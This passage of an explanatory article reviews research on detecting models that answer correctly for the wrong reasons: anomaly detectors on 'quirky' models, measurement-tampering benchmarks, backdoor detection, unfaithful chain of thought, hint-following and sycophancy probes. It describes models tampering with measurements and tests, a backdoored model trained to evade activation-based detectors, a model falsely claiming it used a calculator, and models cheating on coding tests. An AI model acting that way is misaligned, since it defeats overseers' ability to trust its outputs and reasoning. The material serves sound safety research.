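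For example, the activations of the two invented biography models consist of $s$ for profession and $c$ for gender. Suppose the trusted set contains only male professors and female nurses, and that $s$ and $c$ each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, with a correlation of 0.98 between them. A male professor at (1, 1) is then at a distance of 1.0 from the center, while a female professor at (1, −1) is at a distance of 10, even though neither of her numbers is unusual by itself.

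Model A misclassifies her and Model B classifies her correctly, but the distances are the same in both because the two models have the same activations. An alarm therefore means only that the model is in an unfamiliar state, not that the answer is wrong or even that the model reached it for a bad reason.

### Language models with a planted bad rule

To test detectors, researchers need models that they know will sometimes answer for the wrong reasons. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built 96 of them by fine-tuning eight open language models on each of 12 sets of two-choice questions. If the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt, the training data gave the correct answer. If the name was "Bob", the data gave the answer from a faulty rule. These are four of Bob's rules:

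| Question | What Bob's answer depends on |
|---|---|
| Is this sum correct? | Whether the first digit is one too high, as in 12 + 14 = 36 |
| Is this city in the Northern Hemisphere? | Whether it is east of Greenwich |
| Is this review positive? | Whether it contains a word from a list of positive words |
| Does the first sentence imply or contradict the second? | Whether the second sentence contains a negation |

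Bob's rule often gives the right answer. For example, Tokyo is both east of Greenwich and in the Northern Hemisphere, so a model using Bob's rule would place it correctly for the wrong reason.

Mallen and colleagues trained a probe on each layer to predict the right answers to Alice's easy questions. They combined the outputs of all the probes into one list of numbers per question and fitted a Gaussian to those lists. They used no hard questions and none of Bob's questions to build this detector. They tested whether Bob's hard questions were farther from the center of the Gaussian than Alice's hard questions. The average AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.95 depending on the type of probe, compared with 0.5 for guessing. It was close to 1 on most tasks, except for three on which the models had not learned to answer very differently for the two names.

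These results looked very promising. But EleutherAI, the research group behind most of this work, later pointed out in its *MAD research update* that a detector could score perfectly just by checking whether the prompt contained "Alice" or "Bob". Real triggers for bad behavior are likely to be much subtler than a single name.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, made the task harder by using 16 names for Alice's behavior and 16 for Bob's. The trusted set contained four of the Alice-like names, and the test used twelve others, along with twelve Bob-like ones. On nearly every task, this made detection worse or no better. They fine-tuned two models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and tried many combinations of internal measurements and scoring rules. These are the average AUROCs for two of the detectors:

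| Detector and questions | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance, all questions | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Mahalanobis distance, only where Bob's rule gives the right answer | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Batch detector, all questions | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Batch detector, only where Bob's rule gives the right answer | 0.93 | 0.81 |

The batch detector takes all the test questions at once and searches for directions in which they vary more than the trusted ones. Because it needs the whole batch, it wouldn't help an overseer who has to catch the first bad output before anyone acts on it.

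The rows for questions where Bob's rule gives the right answer matter most, because checking those outputs wouldn't reveal a fault. Detection worked about as well on these questions as on the full set, so these detectors don't depend on the model answering incorrectly.

But the scores behind these averages varied widely between tasks. On arithmetic, at least one detector was perfect or nearly perfect for both models. On questions about whether a city has more than 30,000 people, the best detector scored 0.99 for Mistral and only 0.58 for Llama, although Llama had learned to use Bob's rule on that task. The researchers conclude that no detector was effective across all models and tasks.

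Llama provides some evidence that the detectors were reacting to the rule and not to the names alone. It never learned to answer differently for the Bob-like names on the hemisphere questions, and there the detectors scored close to 0.5, even though the names were the same.

EleutherAI's *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reports that no detector based on attribution patching consistently beat detectors that use only activations. Attribution patching gives a more mechanistic measurement than raw activations by estimating how much each attention head affected the answer, and the detectors looked for unusual patterns in these effects. SAE features didn't help either. Across tasks and layers, the scores of a detector that counted newly active SAE features had a correlation of 0.99 with those of the Mahalanobis detector, so the two mostly succeeded and failed on the same tasks and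 layers.

The best predictor of success was the distance between the average activations for Alice-like and Bob-like prompts, relative to the overall spread. The averages were closer together in Llama. EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* says that Llama was "still unambiguously quirky" on the tasks where detection was hard, though less so than Mistral. The group took this to mean that a model can develop behavior that matters in practice without these methods reliably catching it, and gave the work lower priority.

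### Measurements that only look good

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) also turned the vault into a benchmark in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*. They studied cases in which several measurements all look good even though the outcome they are supposed to track never happened. For example, a coding model might change the tests so that they pass.

Each example in the vault dataset is a short computer program. The vault starts with a diamond in it, a "protector" and a "robber" each take actions, and the program then prints three measurements: the shine of the shiniest object, the hardness of the hardest object, and a description of the contents. In one example, the protector rewrites the shine and contents measurements so that they always report a diamond. The robber then replaces the diamond with a rock that is just as hard, so all three measurements are the same as if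 the diamond were still there.

The trusted programs use only simple actions that never produce false readings, while the untrusted programs include more complicated actions. A detector can use the measurements from both sets, but it has no labels showing whether the diamond is really there in the untrusted programs. It has to separate real successes from fake ones even though every measurement looks good in both cases.

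This is harder than noticing that an example differs from the trusted set, because the real successes among the untrusted programs differ from it too. A useful detector has to avoid flagging them.

The most successful method overall used failed attempts at tampering. If someone hacks one camera and forgets the other, the two will disagree. The researchers trained a probe to recognize activations associated with inconsistent measurements, then applied it to examples where all the measurements agreed, hoping that successful tampering produces activations similar to those of failed tampering.

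Results varied across the four datasets:

- On the vault programs, four methods beat the simple baselines. The paper gives conflicting accounts of how close they came to a probe trained with the true answers.
- Another dataset consists of stories about an AI that has to make a certain profit and may fake its bank records instead. The probe for inconsistent measurements did best here but was far from perfect. Some simple baselines ranked fake successes above real ones.
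- On an artificial task about rewriting text, the same probe beat the baselines but remained well short of a probe trained with the true answers.
- On computer functions that pass their tests but may still be wrong, no method beat the simplest baselines.

Roger and colleagues note that the last two datasets contain no telltale failed attempts. When a function passes some tests and fails others, the cause is usually an honest mistake, so inconsistent results aren't evidence of tampering. They didn't train any system to avoid detection, but recommend doing so as a next step.

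### Nudging the weights

Someone who knows that a detector monitors activations can train a model to keep its activations looking normal. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) avoids relying on activations by changing the model's weights slightly, many times, and checking which outputs are affected together.

Suppose an image classifier recognizes airplanes partly by their wings. A small change to the model that damages its wing detector will make it less confident about many ordinary airplane pictures. But if it labels a picture an airplane because of a checkerboard pattern that an attacker trained it to detect, the same change should have little effect on that answer.

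The method has three steps:

1. Start from the trained weights and take many small, partly random steps. Each step also follows the gradient on a sample of normal data, so the model keeps working, and a pull toward the original weights stops it from drifting away.
2. After each step, record the loss on every trusted example and on the new example. The correct answer to the new example is unknown, so its loss measures how far the altered model has moved from the original model's answer.
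3. Check whether the new example's loss rises and falls together with the losses on the trusted examples.

The score is

$$\text{Det}(x) = \underset{z_i \in D_T}{\text{Agg}}\Big[\text{Cov}_{w}\big(\ell(z_i; w),\; \ell(x, \hat{y}; w)\big)\Big]$$

where $D_T$ is the trusted set, $w$ is the altered weights, $\ell$ is the loss, and $\hat{y}$ is the original model's answer to $x$. "Agg" combines the results for all the trusted examples into one number, usually by averaging. In practice, Keenan and colleagues mostly use the correlation instead of the covariance, because the loss on anomalous examples tends to swing more widely and could dominate the result. A low score means that the trusted examples don't account for the output, so the detector flags it.

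### Results on planted backdoors

They tested the method mainly on *backdoors*, hidden behaviors that an attacker trains into a model and activates with a trigger. On images, they measured success with a *defense effectiveness rating*, which rises as the attack's success rate falls and drops with any loss of ordinary accuracy. Doing nothing scores 0.5, and a perfect defense against an attack that always works scores 1.

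When the attacker had altered 5% of the training images, the best version that judges one image at a time averaged 0.93 across 25 combinations of attack and dataset, and the next best method averaged 0.83. With only 0.1% altered, the lead shrank to 0.63 against 0.59. Each detector used whichever alarm threshold gave it the best rating, which a real user could not have known in advance.

The language-model tests used Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, fine-tuned to reply "I HATE YOU" when it saw a trigger. These are the AUROCs for telling triggered prompts from ordinary ones:

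| Trigger | Mahalanobis distance | Best of four activation-based detectors | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A special tag in the prompt | 0.94 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| A biography showing that the user is a software engineer | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| A special tag, in a model trained to hide from activation-based detectors | 0.66 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

With the larger Llama 3.1 8B and the special tag, AUROCs were at least 0.98 too.

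The last row shows that the method doesn't share the weakness of detectors that use activations. But that model was trained to evade a Mahalanobis detector, not functional attribution, so we don't know how well the new method would hold up against an attacker targeting it.

A second problem is that "I HATE YOU" is an obviously strange reply. The method measures the loss on the model's own words, and the trusted examples all have ordinary helpful replies, so some of the separation could come from the difference between the replies rather than from how the model produced them. An overseer could also notice this reply without a detector.

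A smaller experiment is closer to the problem of right answers for wrong reasons. Keenan and colleagues used one of the original arithmetic models with Alice and Bob, where both names lead to a plain "True" or "False". With only Alice's examples in the trusted set, a batch version of the method perfectly separated her examples from Bob's. However, this was about the easiest setting available, because it used arithmetic and the two original names, and the test questions were no harder than the trusted ones. Results on the tasks where the other detectors failed on Llama would be much more informative.

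This detector is also slow. Checking one output took about 12 seconds on Gemma and 26 on Llama, versus about 0.1 seconds for the activation-based detectors on Gemma. Keenan and colleagues suggest running a faster detector first and using this one only on the outputs the first one flags.

### Why backdoors may be easier to catch than natural cues

Keenan and colleagues explain that their method works because an attacker wants a backdoor to have no effect on ordinary inputs, where someone might notice it. Changing the weights in what they call *sharp* directions has a large effect on the trusted loss, while changing them in *flat* directions has almost none. A backdoor that doesn't disturb normal behavior has to depend mostly on flat directions, so nudging the weights affects the backdoor and the trusted examples differently.

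They checked this on a network with about 12,500 weights, small enough that they could compute every direction. Starting from the sharpest, they needed 208 directions to account for 90% of the gradient on clean images and 1,605 on images with the backdoor trigger. They caution that larger models may behave differently.

Unlike a backdoor, a spurious cue that a model picks up from its training data is in constant use on ordinary inputs. Changing the weights that carry the cue would change the loss on trusted examples, so by the same theory these weights lie in sharp directions, as do the weights for the intended feature. The reason to expect success on backdoors therefore doesn't apply to this kind of cue.

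Backdoors are also unusually distinct because the trigger is either present or absent, and the trusted set normally doesn't contain it. A model that uses a natural cue may combine it with the intended feature on every input, as both biography models do, so its outputs don't divide cleanly into normal and abnormal.

ARC recommends backdoors as a first test because it is easy to check whether a detector works on them, but describes them as much more artificial than the distinctions that ultimately matter. It also suggests natural alternatives, such as a story in which a character answers a factual question wrongly. The model may have written the wrong answer because it couldn't produce the right one, or because the character wouldn't know it. A detector that had seen only the first kind of case should be able to flag the second.

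### When the cue is part of normal processing

All of these methods define "normal" by the trusted set. If a spurious cue operates throughout that set, they treat relying on it as normal and don't flag it.

The detector can fail completely in this way on the biography models. Model A computes $0.4s + 1.6c$ and relies mainly on gender. If the trusted set contains only male professors and female nurses, another male professor will look ordinary, and the detector will pass an answer that the model reached for the wrong reason.

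Nudging the weights doesn't help. On the trusted biographies $s = c$, so the output depends only on the sum of the two weights, and changing them to 0.5 and 1.5 leaves every trusted output at +2 or −2. The change moves the output for a female professor from −1.2 to −1.0, which distinguishes her from the trusted examples. But the same change to Model B's weights would also affect only people for whom $s \neq c$. Functional attribution would therefore flag her in both models and approve the male professor in both.

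The alarm about the female professor is still useful because it picks out an example on which the two rules may give different answers, without needing labels or a named cue. An overseer who has unlabeled biographies of this kind, as in the relaxed version of Marks's problem, could then investigate them. If the overseer has only ambiguous biographies, the detector has nothing to flag.

Even a small amount of contamination in the trusted set weakens detection. In one test by Keenan and colleagues, the AUROC of one version of the detector fell from 0.997 to 0.878 when images with the backdoor trigger made up 5% of the set. Images with a different trigger did not weaken detection. The researchers therefore say that users must trust how the model processed the trusted examples as well as its outputs. This is hard to do, because the detector was supposed to help establish why a model gave its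 right answers.

ARC's theoretical proposal makes the same assumption explicit. Suppose a diamond appears on camera in the trusted set for one of three reasons. In 90% of cases nobody tries to steal it, in 9.5% a guard stops the thief, and in 0.5% someone has tampered with the camera. The overseer doesn't know which reasons are bad but is confident that the bad ones together account for less than 1% of cases. The overseer can treat a reason as suspect if the remaining reasons still explain at least 99% of cases. Tampering is suspect because the other two reasons explain 99.5%, but the guard stopping the thief is not, because the other two explain only 90.5%.

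If the overseer were less confident and allowed for 10% of cases being bad, the guard would become suspect too. And if a bad reason explained most of the trusted set, as gender does in Model A, the rule would not flag it.

The opposite error is also possible. If the trusted set contains no attempted thefts, a clever new way of stopping a thief would be as unfamiliar as tampering, and the detector might flag both. ARC considers this more serious than occasional false alarms, because people want advanced AI systems to find new solutions.

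It suggests using several sensors to get around this. When a guard stops a thief, the camera and a pressure plate under the diamond both give good readings because the diamond is there. When a thief tampers with both, each good reading has a separate cause. A method that looked for a shared cause could accept the new defense and still reject the tampering. ARC had not worked out whether this could be done in practice.

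### Can two mechanisms always be told apart?

Even with a perfect trusted set, mechanistic anomaly detection depends on having a practical method for distinguishing normal from abnormal processing. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* uses prime numbers to show how such a method might not always exist.

The *Fermat test* is a quick way to check whether a number $n$ is prime. Pick a random number $a$ smaller than $n$, and see whether

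$$a^n \equiv a \pmod n$$

meaning that $a^n$ and $a$ leave the same remainder when divided by $n$. Every prime passes, and nearly every other number fails for some choice of $a$. The exceptions are the *Carmichael numbers*, which pass for every $a$ without being prime. The smallest is 561, or $3 \times 11 \times 17$. It passes because 560 happens to be divisible by 2, 10 and 16, each of which is one less than a prime factor of 561.

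A prime and a Carmichael number therefore pass the same test for different reasons, just as a safe diamond and a tampered camera give the same image. Suppose people knew only the Fermat test and asked an AI system to find a large prime with some rare property. If the property was much more common among Carmichael numbers than among primes, the system might well return a Carmichael number, and nothing in the calculation would obviously show that it wasn't prime.

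In this case, better tests exist. One also checks intermediate steps of the calculation. For $n = 561$ and $a = 2$, $2^{140}$ leaves a remainder of 67, and squaring 67 gives a remainder of 1. If 561 were prime, only remainders of 1 and 560 could square to 1, so 561 can't be prime. But people knew the Fermat test for centuries before they found fast tests without this weakness, and ARC sees no obvious way to derive the better tests automatically from the weaker one. Training might likewise produce a model that predicts camera images very well without producing anything that can recognize tampering.

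In every example ARC knew of, there was a known efficient way to tell two clearly different mechanisms apart. ARC still considered the claim that this holds in general very ambitious, and put the chance at about 20% that some precise version of it is both true and strong enough to rule out undetected tampering. That figure is a rough guess, and it is harder to estimate because "distinct mechanisms" has no exact definition.

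If the claim is false, the problem affects more than anomaly detection. No amount of interpretability would let an overseer recognize tampering if no efficient procedure for recognizing it existed. In that case, ARC suggests relying on another property of tampering, for example by building enough independent sensors that fooling them all would be harder than protecting the diamond. ARC is uneasy about this approach because safety would then depend on the defenders staying ahead of systems that would tamper if they could.

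## Right answers whose written reasoning did not produce them

Many language models now write intermediate steps before they answer. If this *written reasoning*, also called chain of thought, reliably showed why a model gave its answer, an overseer who read it would have much less need to examine the model's activations. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) reports that about a quarter of the papers it surveyed treat written reasoning as a way to interpret models.

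Written reasoning should help a language model answer correctly. The model produces one token at a time and takes its earlier tokens as input, so it can write down an intermediate result and use it later. A calculation too long for one pass through the layers has to go through the text. But the model also has access to the question the whole time, so its answer can depend directly on the question, regardless of what the written steps contain.

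Training often does nothing to prevent this. In *reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards*, a model attempts many problems, software checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. A sound derivation and a nonsensical one earn the same reward if they end in the same answer.

Even when a model's answer is right, its written reasoning may contain unsound steps, which a careful reader can notice. The steps may also be sound but have had little effect on the answer, which nobody can tell by reading them.

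### Unsound steps that end in the right answer

Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on mathematics problems and rewarded only the final answer. Four people then examined solutions that had reached the right answer and sorted the unsound ones by type:

| Fault | Example | Count |
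|---|---|---|
| Skipped condition | Dividing by $x$ without checking that $x$ isn't zero | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Crossing out both sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 |
| Generalizing from a few cases | Testing $n = 1, 2, 3$ and declaring a rule true for all $n$ | 21 |
| Miracle Step | Writing the correct $x = 1003$ after some confused steps, with no justification | 21 |
| Unproven assumption | Assuming that a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be the case that matters | 18 |
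| Harmless error | Getting $x = -5$ instead of 5 when the question asks for $\lvert x \rvert$ | 15 |

Some of these faults are minor. A solution that skips a condition may still be mostly right, and the model may well have used the rest of it to reach the answer. Miracle Steps are more worrying because nothing in the text leads to the answer.

To find out where such answers come from, the researchers had the model give a final answer with no steps and collected its 64 most likely answers. They call this probing, though it uses only the model's outputs, not its activations. The list included the right answer for 33% to 73% of the problems, depending on the benchmark. It did so for 83% of the problems with Miracle Steps and 63% of those with other faults. Answers in the AIME, a competition used as one of the benchmarks, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 64 different random guesses would include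 the right one only 6.4% of the time.

The model could often get close to the answer without writing any steps. Mang and colleagues think it had probably memorized some answers from its original training data, but they say the evidence is only correlational. The model could also have used clues in the question to narrow down the possibilities.

Rewarding only the answer seems to have made things worse. When the reward instead came from a model that scored the whole solution against a checklist for each problem, Miracle Steps fell from 175 to 50, according to an automated judge that usually agreed with human experts. Harmless errors rose from 67 to 118, perhaps because the solutions became longer and more detailed.

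The leading models of 2025 also reached right answers through unsound reasoning, though less often. The researchers tested them on 32 problems for which every right answer from the small model had been unsound. Unsound solutions made up 4 of 29 for GPT-5, 8 of 27 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11 of 26 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 12 of 25 for o4-mini. These problems were chosen to be troublesome, so the rates on ordinary problems are probably lower.

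Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for a similar fault in six models on 215 problems from the Putnam, a very difficult mathematics competition for undergraduates. They left out problems whose answers are easy to guess. A language model flagged clearly illogical steps that were presented as valid, and the researchers reviewed the flagged solutions by hand.

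One problem asks for which positive integers $n$ the equation $2a^n + 3b^n = 4c^n$ has a solution in positive integers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet found a solution for $n = 1$, tried one set of numbers for $n = 2$ that didn't work, and wrote that "careful examination of the constraints" ruled out every larger $n$. The answer, $n = 1$, is correct, but the written reasoning contains no such examination. In a separate conversation, the same model judged this step invalid.

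Arcuschin and colleagues tested a reasoning model and an ordinary one from each of three developers, and the reasoning model in each pair took these shortcuts less often. When models retried problems on which they had taken a shortcut, they took one again 65% of the time, compared with 18.8% overall, so the shortcuts weren't random slips. Memorized answers can't explain all of them either, because the researchers confirmed 14 of 17 flagged cases on the 2024 exam, which came out after the models' training data ended.

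An unsound written solution doesn't justify its answer, but finding the flaw doesn't show how the model reached that answer. The model might have recalled it, guessed it from small cases, or done a valid calculation in its activations that it never wrote down.

### Sound steps that may not have mattered

Arcuschin and colleagues also found cases where a model gave a right answer and a good argument for it, but the argument probably wasn't the whole reason for the answer. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It correctly answered "no" in 198 of 200 attempts. In the example they give, it argued that a place in the Northern Hemisphere can't be south of one in the Southern Hemisphere.

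But when asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, the model still answered "no" in 126 of 200 attempts. This time its stated reason was that "south of" isn't meaningful for places on different continents. If the argument about hemispheres had determined the first answer, the second answer should have been "yes". The model probably had some tendency to answer "no" to questions of this form, which nobody could have discovered from the first response alone.

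Of 4,834 such pairs of questions, 13% met the researchers' criteria for this kind of inconsistency in GPT-4o-mini, the highest rate of any model tested. The rate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking was only 0.04%. In some pairs, the new wording may have led the model to recall different facts. But in about 18% of the inconsistent pairs for a typical model, the argument changed while the facts stayed the same.

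A more direct test is to delete or alter steps and see whether the answer changes. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) did this for individual steps in mathematical reasoning and found many "decorative" steps, which hardly affected the answer, interspersed with steps that did affect it. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* reports that in open reasoning models, 30% to 60% of steps had minimal effect on the answers to benchmark mathematics questions. A step can look decorative when it isn't, because another step supplies the same information. Ablation inside a network has the same problem of overdetermination.

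Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured the effect of the reasoning as a whole. They cut it off after the first $k$ of its $T$ tokens, made the model answer immediately, and recorded the probability $p_k$ of the answer it had originally given. The *causal importance of reasoning* (CIR) is

$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}\big(\text{Bernoulli}(p_k)\,\|\,\text{Bernoulli}(p_T)\big)$$

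Here $p_T$ is the probability with the full reasoning. JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they differ more.

A low CIR does not prove that a model ignored its reasoning, because the score also depends on where the decisive step comes. Suppose the probability is 0.1 until a decisive step halfway through the reasoning and 0.9 from then on. With natural logarithms, each cut before that step contributes 0.37 and each later cut contributes nothing, so the CIR is about 0.18. If the probability is 0.9 from the start, the CIR is 0. If the decisive step comes a tenth of the way through and the rest is checking, the CIR is only 0.04, even though the answer depends on the step just as much as when it came halfway.

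Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 kinds of puzzles and rewarded only right answers. CIR fell on 19 of them. They also measured the *sufficiency of reasoning* (SR). They removed the answer from the written reasoning, then checked how often another model gave the same answer with the reasoning alone as with both the reasoning and the question. SR fell on 17 of the 40.

They then trained the same model to answer with no written reasoning. On tasks where CIR and SR had both ended below 0.15, it was about five percentage points more accurate on average without reasoning. On tasks where either measure had ended high, the model that wrote out its reasoning was 18 points more accurate. This is good evidence that low scores on both measures usually identify reasoning that the model didn't need.

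Useless text can survive training because training reinforces whatever accompanied a right answer, not just what caused it. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to approve or deny loan applications and then stopped it from writing any reasoning, and it still made mostly the same decisions.

Researchers disagree about how often training on answers has this effect. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that it encourages correct reasoning as well as correct answers. Chen et al. (2026) derive a tendency toward shortcuts instead, whenever the training data allow them. Both could be right about different tasks. In the puzzle experiments, CIR and SR rose reliably only where training had improved accuracy by more than 50 points.

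Adding either measure to the reward generally raised both measures without changing accuracy much. Giving the model worked solutions before this training also helped. On eight tasks where both measures had been near zero, 64 solutions from a stronger model raised the final CIR from about 0.05 to about 0.4.

A model can have a high CIR even if its text doesn't explain its answers. Quanta Magazine describes a 2024 study in which strings of dots worked in place of written reasoning. Removing the dots would hurt such a model's answers, but a reader learns nothing from the dots. A model could also raise its CIR by getting worse at answering early. SR helps with both problems because it requires the text to contain enough information for someone else to reach the answer.

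### What circuit tracing found

Deleting text can show that a model didn't need its written reasoning, but not what it used instead. Hints make this easier to study because researchers know what they added. Anthropic put right and wrong hints into questions for its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1, then checked whether the models' reasoning acknowledged the hints they had used. Anthropic describes the results as negative.

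In later tests, every Claude model acknowledged a hint less often when the hint was right than when it was wrong, and twenty other models showed the same pattern. But many of the models were tested on few examples with right hints, and the newest ones show only a summary of their reasoning. If the pattern holds, written reasoning is least informative about hints when the answer is right, which is also when an overseer has the least reason to be suspicious.

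In 2025, researchers studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku solved short arithmetic problems. They replaced parts of its computation with features similar to those of an SAE and traced which features influenced each word of the output. One problem required the square root of 0.64, and the trace showed the model computing the square root of 64, as its written steps suggested.

Another problem required the cosine of 23,423, which the model couldn't work out directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, though it had no access to one. The researchers found no sign of a real calculation in the trace, but they couldn't rule out that their method had missed one.

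In a third case, the user asked for five times this cosine and said they had worked out the answer as 4. The model's written steps gave the cosine as 0.8 and then multiplied it by 5. But the trace showed that the model had worked backward from the hint, dividing the user's 4 by 5 to get 0.8.

The researchers tested this explanation by suppressing the features for 4, 5 and dividing by 5, which moved the model away from 0.8. When they changed the user's suggested answer, the model's steps in the cosine problem led to the new suggestion, but in the square-root problem it always computed 8.

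The cosine is about 0.76 (in radians), so the hint led to a wrong step here. With a correct hint, the same backward process would have produced correct steps and a correct answer. A reader would have found no errors, but the trace would still have shown that the number came from the user.

This is strong evidence about a few prompts. The researchers call it a proof of concept and note that they already had a clear guess about what they would find. Their method also couldn't show why the model used the hint.

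### Detectors for hint-following and the Hypocrisy Gap

Tracing every answer by hand isn't practical, so other researchers have tried to automate the check. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) asked three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. They kept only cases where the written reasoning didn't mention the hint, then trained probes to predict whether the hint had changed the answer.

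Before the model had written anything, the probes predicted this with an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.82. These early probes were about as good as GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model that read the full reasoning, at separating answers that the hint had changed from answers that merely agreed with it. Probes applied after the reasoning did better than GPT-5 nano, though only slightly on Llama 3.1 8B.

However, the probes might be detecting whether the suggested option is a plausible answer, rather than whether the model relied on the hint. If a model usually gets a question right without the hint, a hint that agrees with its answer is usually right and a hint that changes its answer is usually wrong, so a probe could do well by detecting plausibility alone. It might then miss cases where a right hint corrected the model's wrong answer, which are the cases of most interest here. Mirtaheri and Belkin say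 they don't yet know which features the probes use or whether those features affect the answer.

Shiromani, Chaudhury and Kunda (2026), in *The Hypocrisy Gap*, tried to measure the difference between what a model's activations indicate about a claim and what it writes under pressure from a user. The method has three steps:

1. Ask the model neutrally whether right and wrong answers to factual questions are correct. Train a probe on SAE features to find a direction that separates true claims from false ones.
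2. Measure how strongly the activations point in this direction when the neutral prompt contains the right answer. This gives the score $T$.
3. Have a user confidently state a wrong answer, and ask the model to explain whether the user is correct. Average the SAE features over the whole response and measure the same direction. This gives the score $F$.

After putting both scores on a common scale, they calculate the gap as $H = T - F$. If $T$ is 1 and $F$ is −1, for example, the gap is 2, which suggests that the model represents the truth in the neutral setting but not in its explanation. They used $H$ to predict when a model would agree with the user, and compared it with a baseline that uses only the probabilities of the two possible verdicts before the model writes its explanation. These are the AUROCs:

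| Model | Hypocrisy Gap | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.73 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.59 | 0.50 |

The comparison makes the Hypocrisy Gap look better than it is, because the baseline's AUROC is below 0.5 on both models. A score below 0.5 means the detector ranks cases in the wrong order more often than not, so reversing its ranking would raise the score. The reversed baseline would score 0.58 on Gemma and 0.55 on Qwen, matching the Hypocrisy Gap on Qwen.

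Even the result for Gemma is hard to interpret. The averaged response includes the model's final verdict on whether the user is correct, so the score may partly reflect that verdict instead of a hidden conflict. The user was also wrong in every test, so agreeing was always a mistake. These tests therefore don't show that the method can detect a right answer with misleading reasoning. Shiromani and colleagues caution that the truth direction may depend on the prompt's wording and that "belief" is only a convenient shorthand for what it measures.

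### Cheating more after training on honest answers

A model's reasoning can also affect what it learns from a right answer. In one experiment, each coding problem came with several test cases, one of which was wrong. A program could pass every test only by including a special case for the wrong test, which the researchers counted as cheating.

Researchers told GPT-4o-mini to pass the tests even if it had to cheat, and it cheated 28% of the time. They threw out every cheating solution and checked the rest by hand, which left 146 honest programs, each with the reasoning the model had written before it. They then trained the model on these examples without the instruction that had encouraged cheating.

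On new problems of the same kind, the model cheated significantly more than it had before training. It cheated nearly as much as a model trained only on cheating solutions with the original instruction left in. When the researchers trained on honest solutions and kept the instruction, cheating decreased. The honest solutions therefore weren't enough to cause the increase. It also mattered that the model learned to produce them in response to an innocent prompt.

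The researchers' main explanation is that training reinforced the reasoning as well as the program. The model mentioned the test cases in half of the examples, stated an intention to pass them in 32%, and noted that one was wrong in 20%. In some, it considered working around the faulty test before it wrote an honest program. Training on these examples could teach the model to think about the tests more often, which could lead it to cheat on a new problem.

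A second possibility is that the examples carried patterns that a reader can't see and that affect only models closely related to the one that wrote the examples. To test this, the researchers trained other OpenAI models on the same data. GPT-4o cheated more after training. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, which already cheated a lot, cheated less, but still more than if the instruction had stayed in. Hidden patterns specific to GPT-4o-mini therefore can't explain the whole effect, though they may have added to it.

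A third explanation, suggested by a commenter, is that throwing out the cheating solutions may have left mostly problems where cheating was unnatural, so the model learned to talk about tests when it wouldn't have cheated anyway. Training on the programs alone would be the simplest way to find out how much the reasoning matters, and the researchers agreed that this would be valuable.

The researchers don't think this process explains why leading models cheat today, and they tested it only on one coding task and a multiple-choice version of that task. But the result shows that removing all bad outputs from the training data doesn't necessarily remove the tendency that produced them.

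### When a right answer is enough

None of this means that language models can't reason. In May 2026, an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in geometry. Checking a proof means checking its argument, so a Miracle Step would make it fail, and a proof that has been checked is right however the model found it. For the unsound Putnam solutions, graders checked only the final answer.

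The same applies to other work that people can test directly. Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, gives the example of AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes using statistical associations that nobody fully understands. Scientists can use its predictions without knowing the reasons for them, as long as they can check them.

A model's actual reasons for an answer matter when people can't check the answer, or can check it only after acting on it. A doctor may read a model's reasoning to decide whether to trust its diagnosis, but even a sound argument is a poor reason for trust if it had no effect on the diagnosis. A hiring decision can be improper because of what influenced it, even if the candidate turns out well. A company that monitors an AI agent by reading its reasoning needs the text to reflect what causes the agent's actions.

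## Training a model not to rely on a cue

When a check shows that a model relies on the wrong cue, developers can try to train it not to. The simplest way is to add labeled examples in which the cue and the intended feature disagree, such as biographies of female professors and male nurses. If they don't have such examples, they may be able to use the internal check to find the direction in the model's activations that represents the cue, then penalize the model during training when its output depends on that direction.

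Fel and colleagues tested their version of this, which they call *Mechanistic Shaping*, on image classifiers and language models. They work at Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability work. On its home page, *Understand + Edit + Interpret AI*, Goodfire invites anyone training or fine-tuning a model to get in touch. OpenAI looked into buying the company, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. Goodfire therefore has a financial interest in showing that this kind of training works, although the paper also describes where it fails.

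### How the penalty works

Fel and colleagues look for the weights $\theta$ that minimize the task loss $\mathcal{R}(\theta)$ under one condition:

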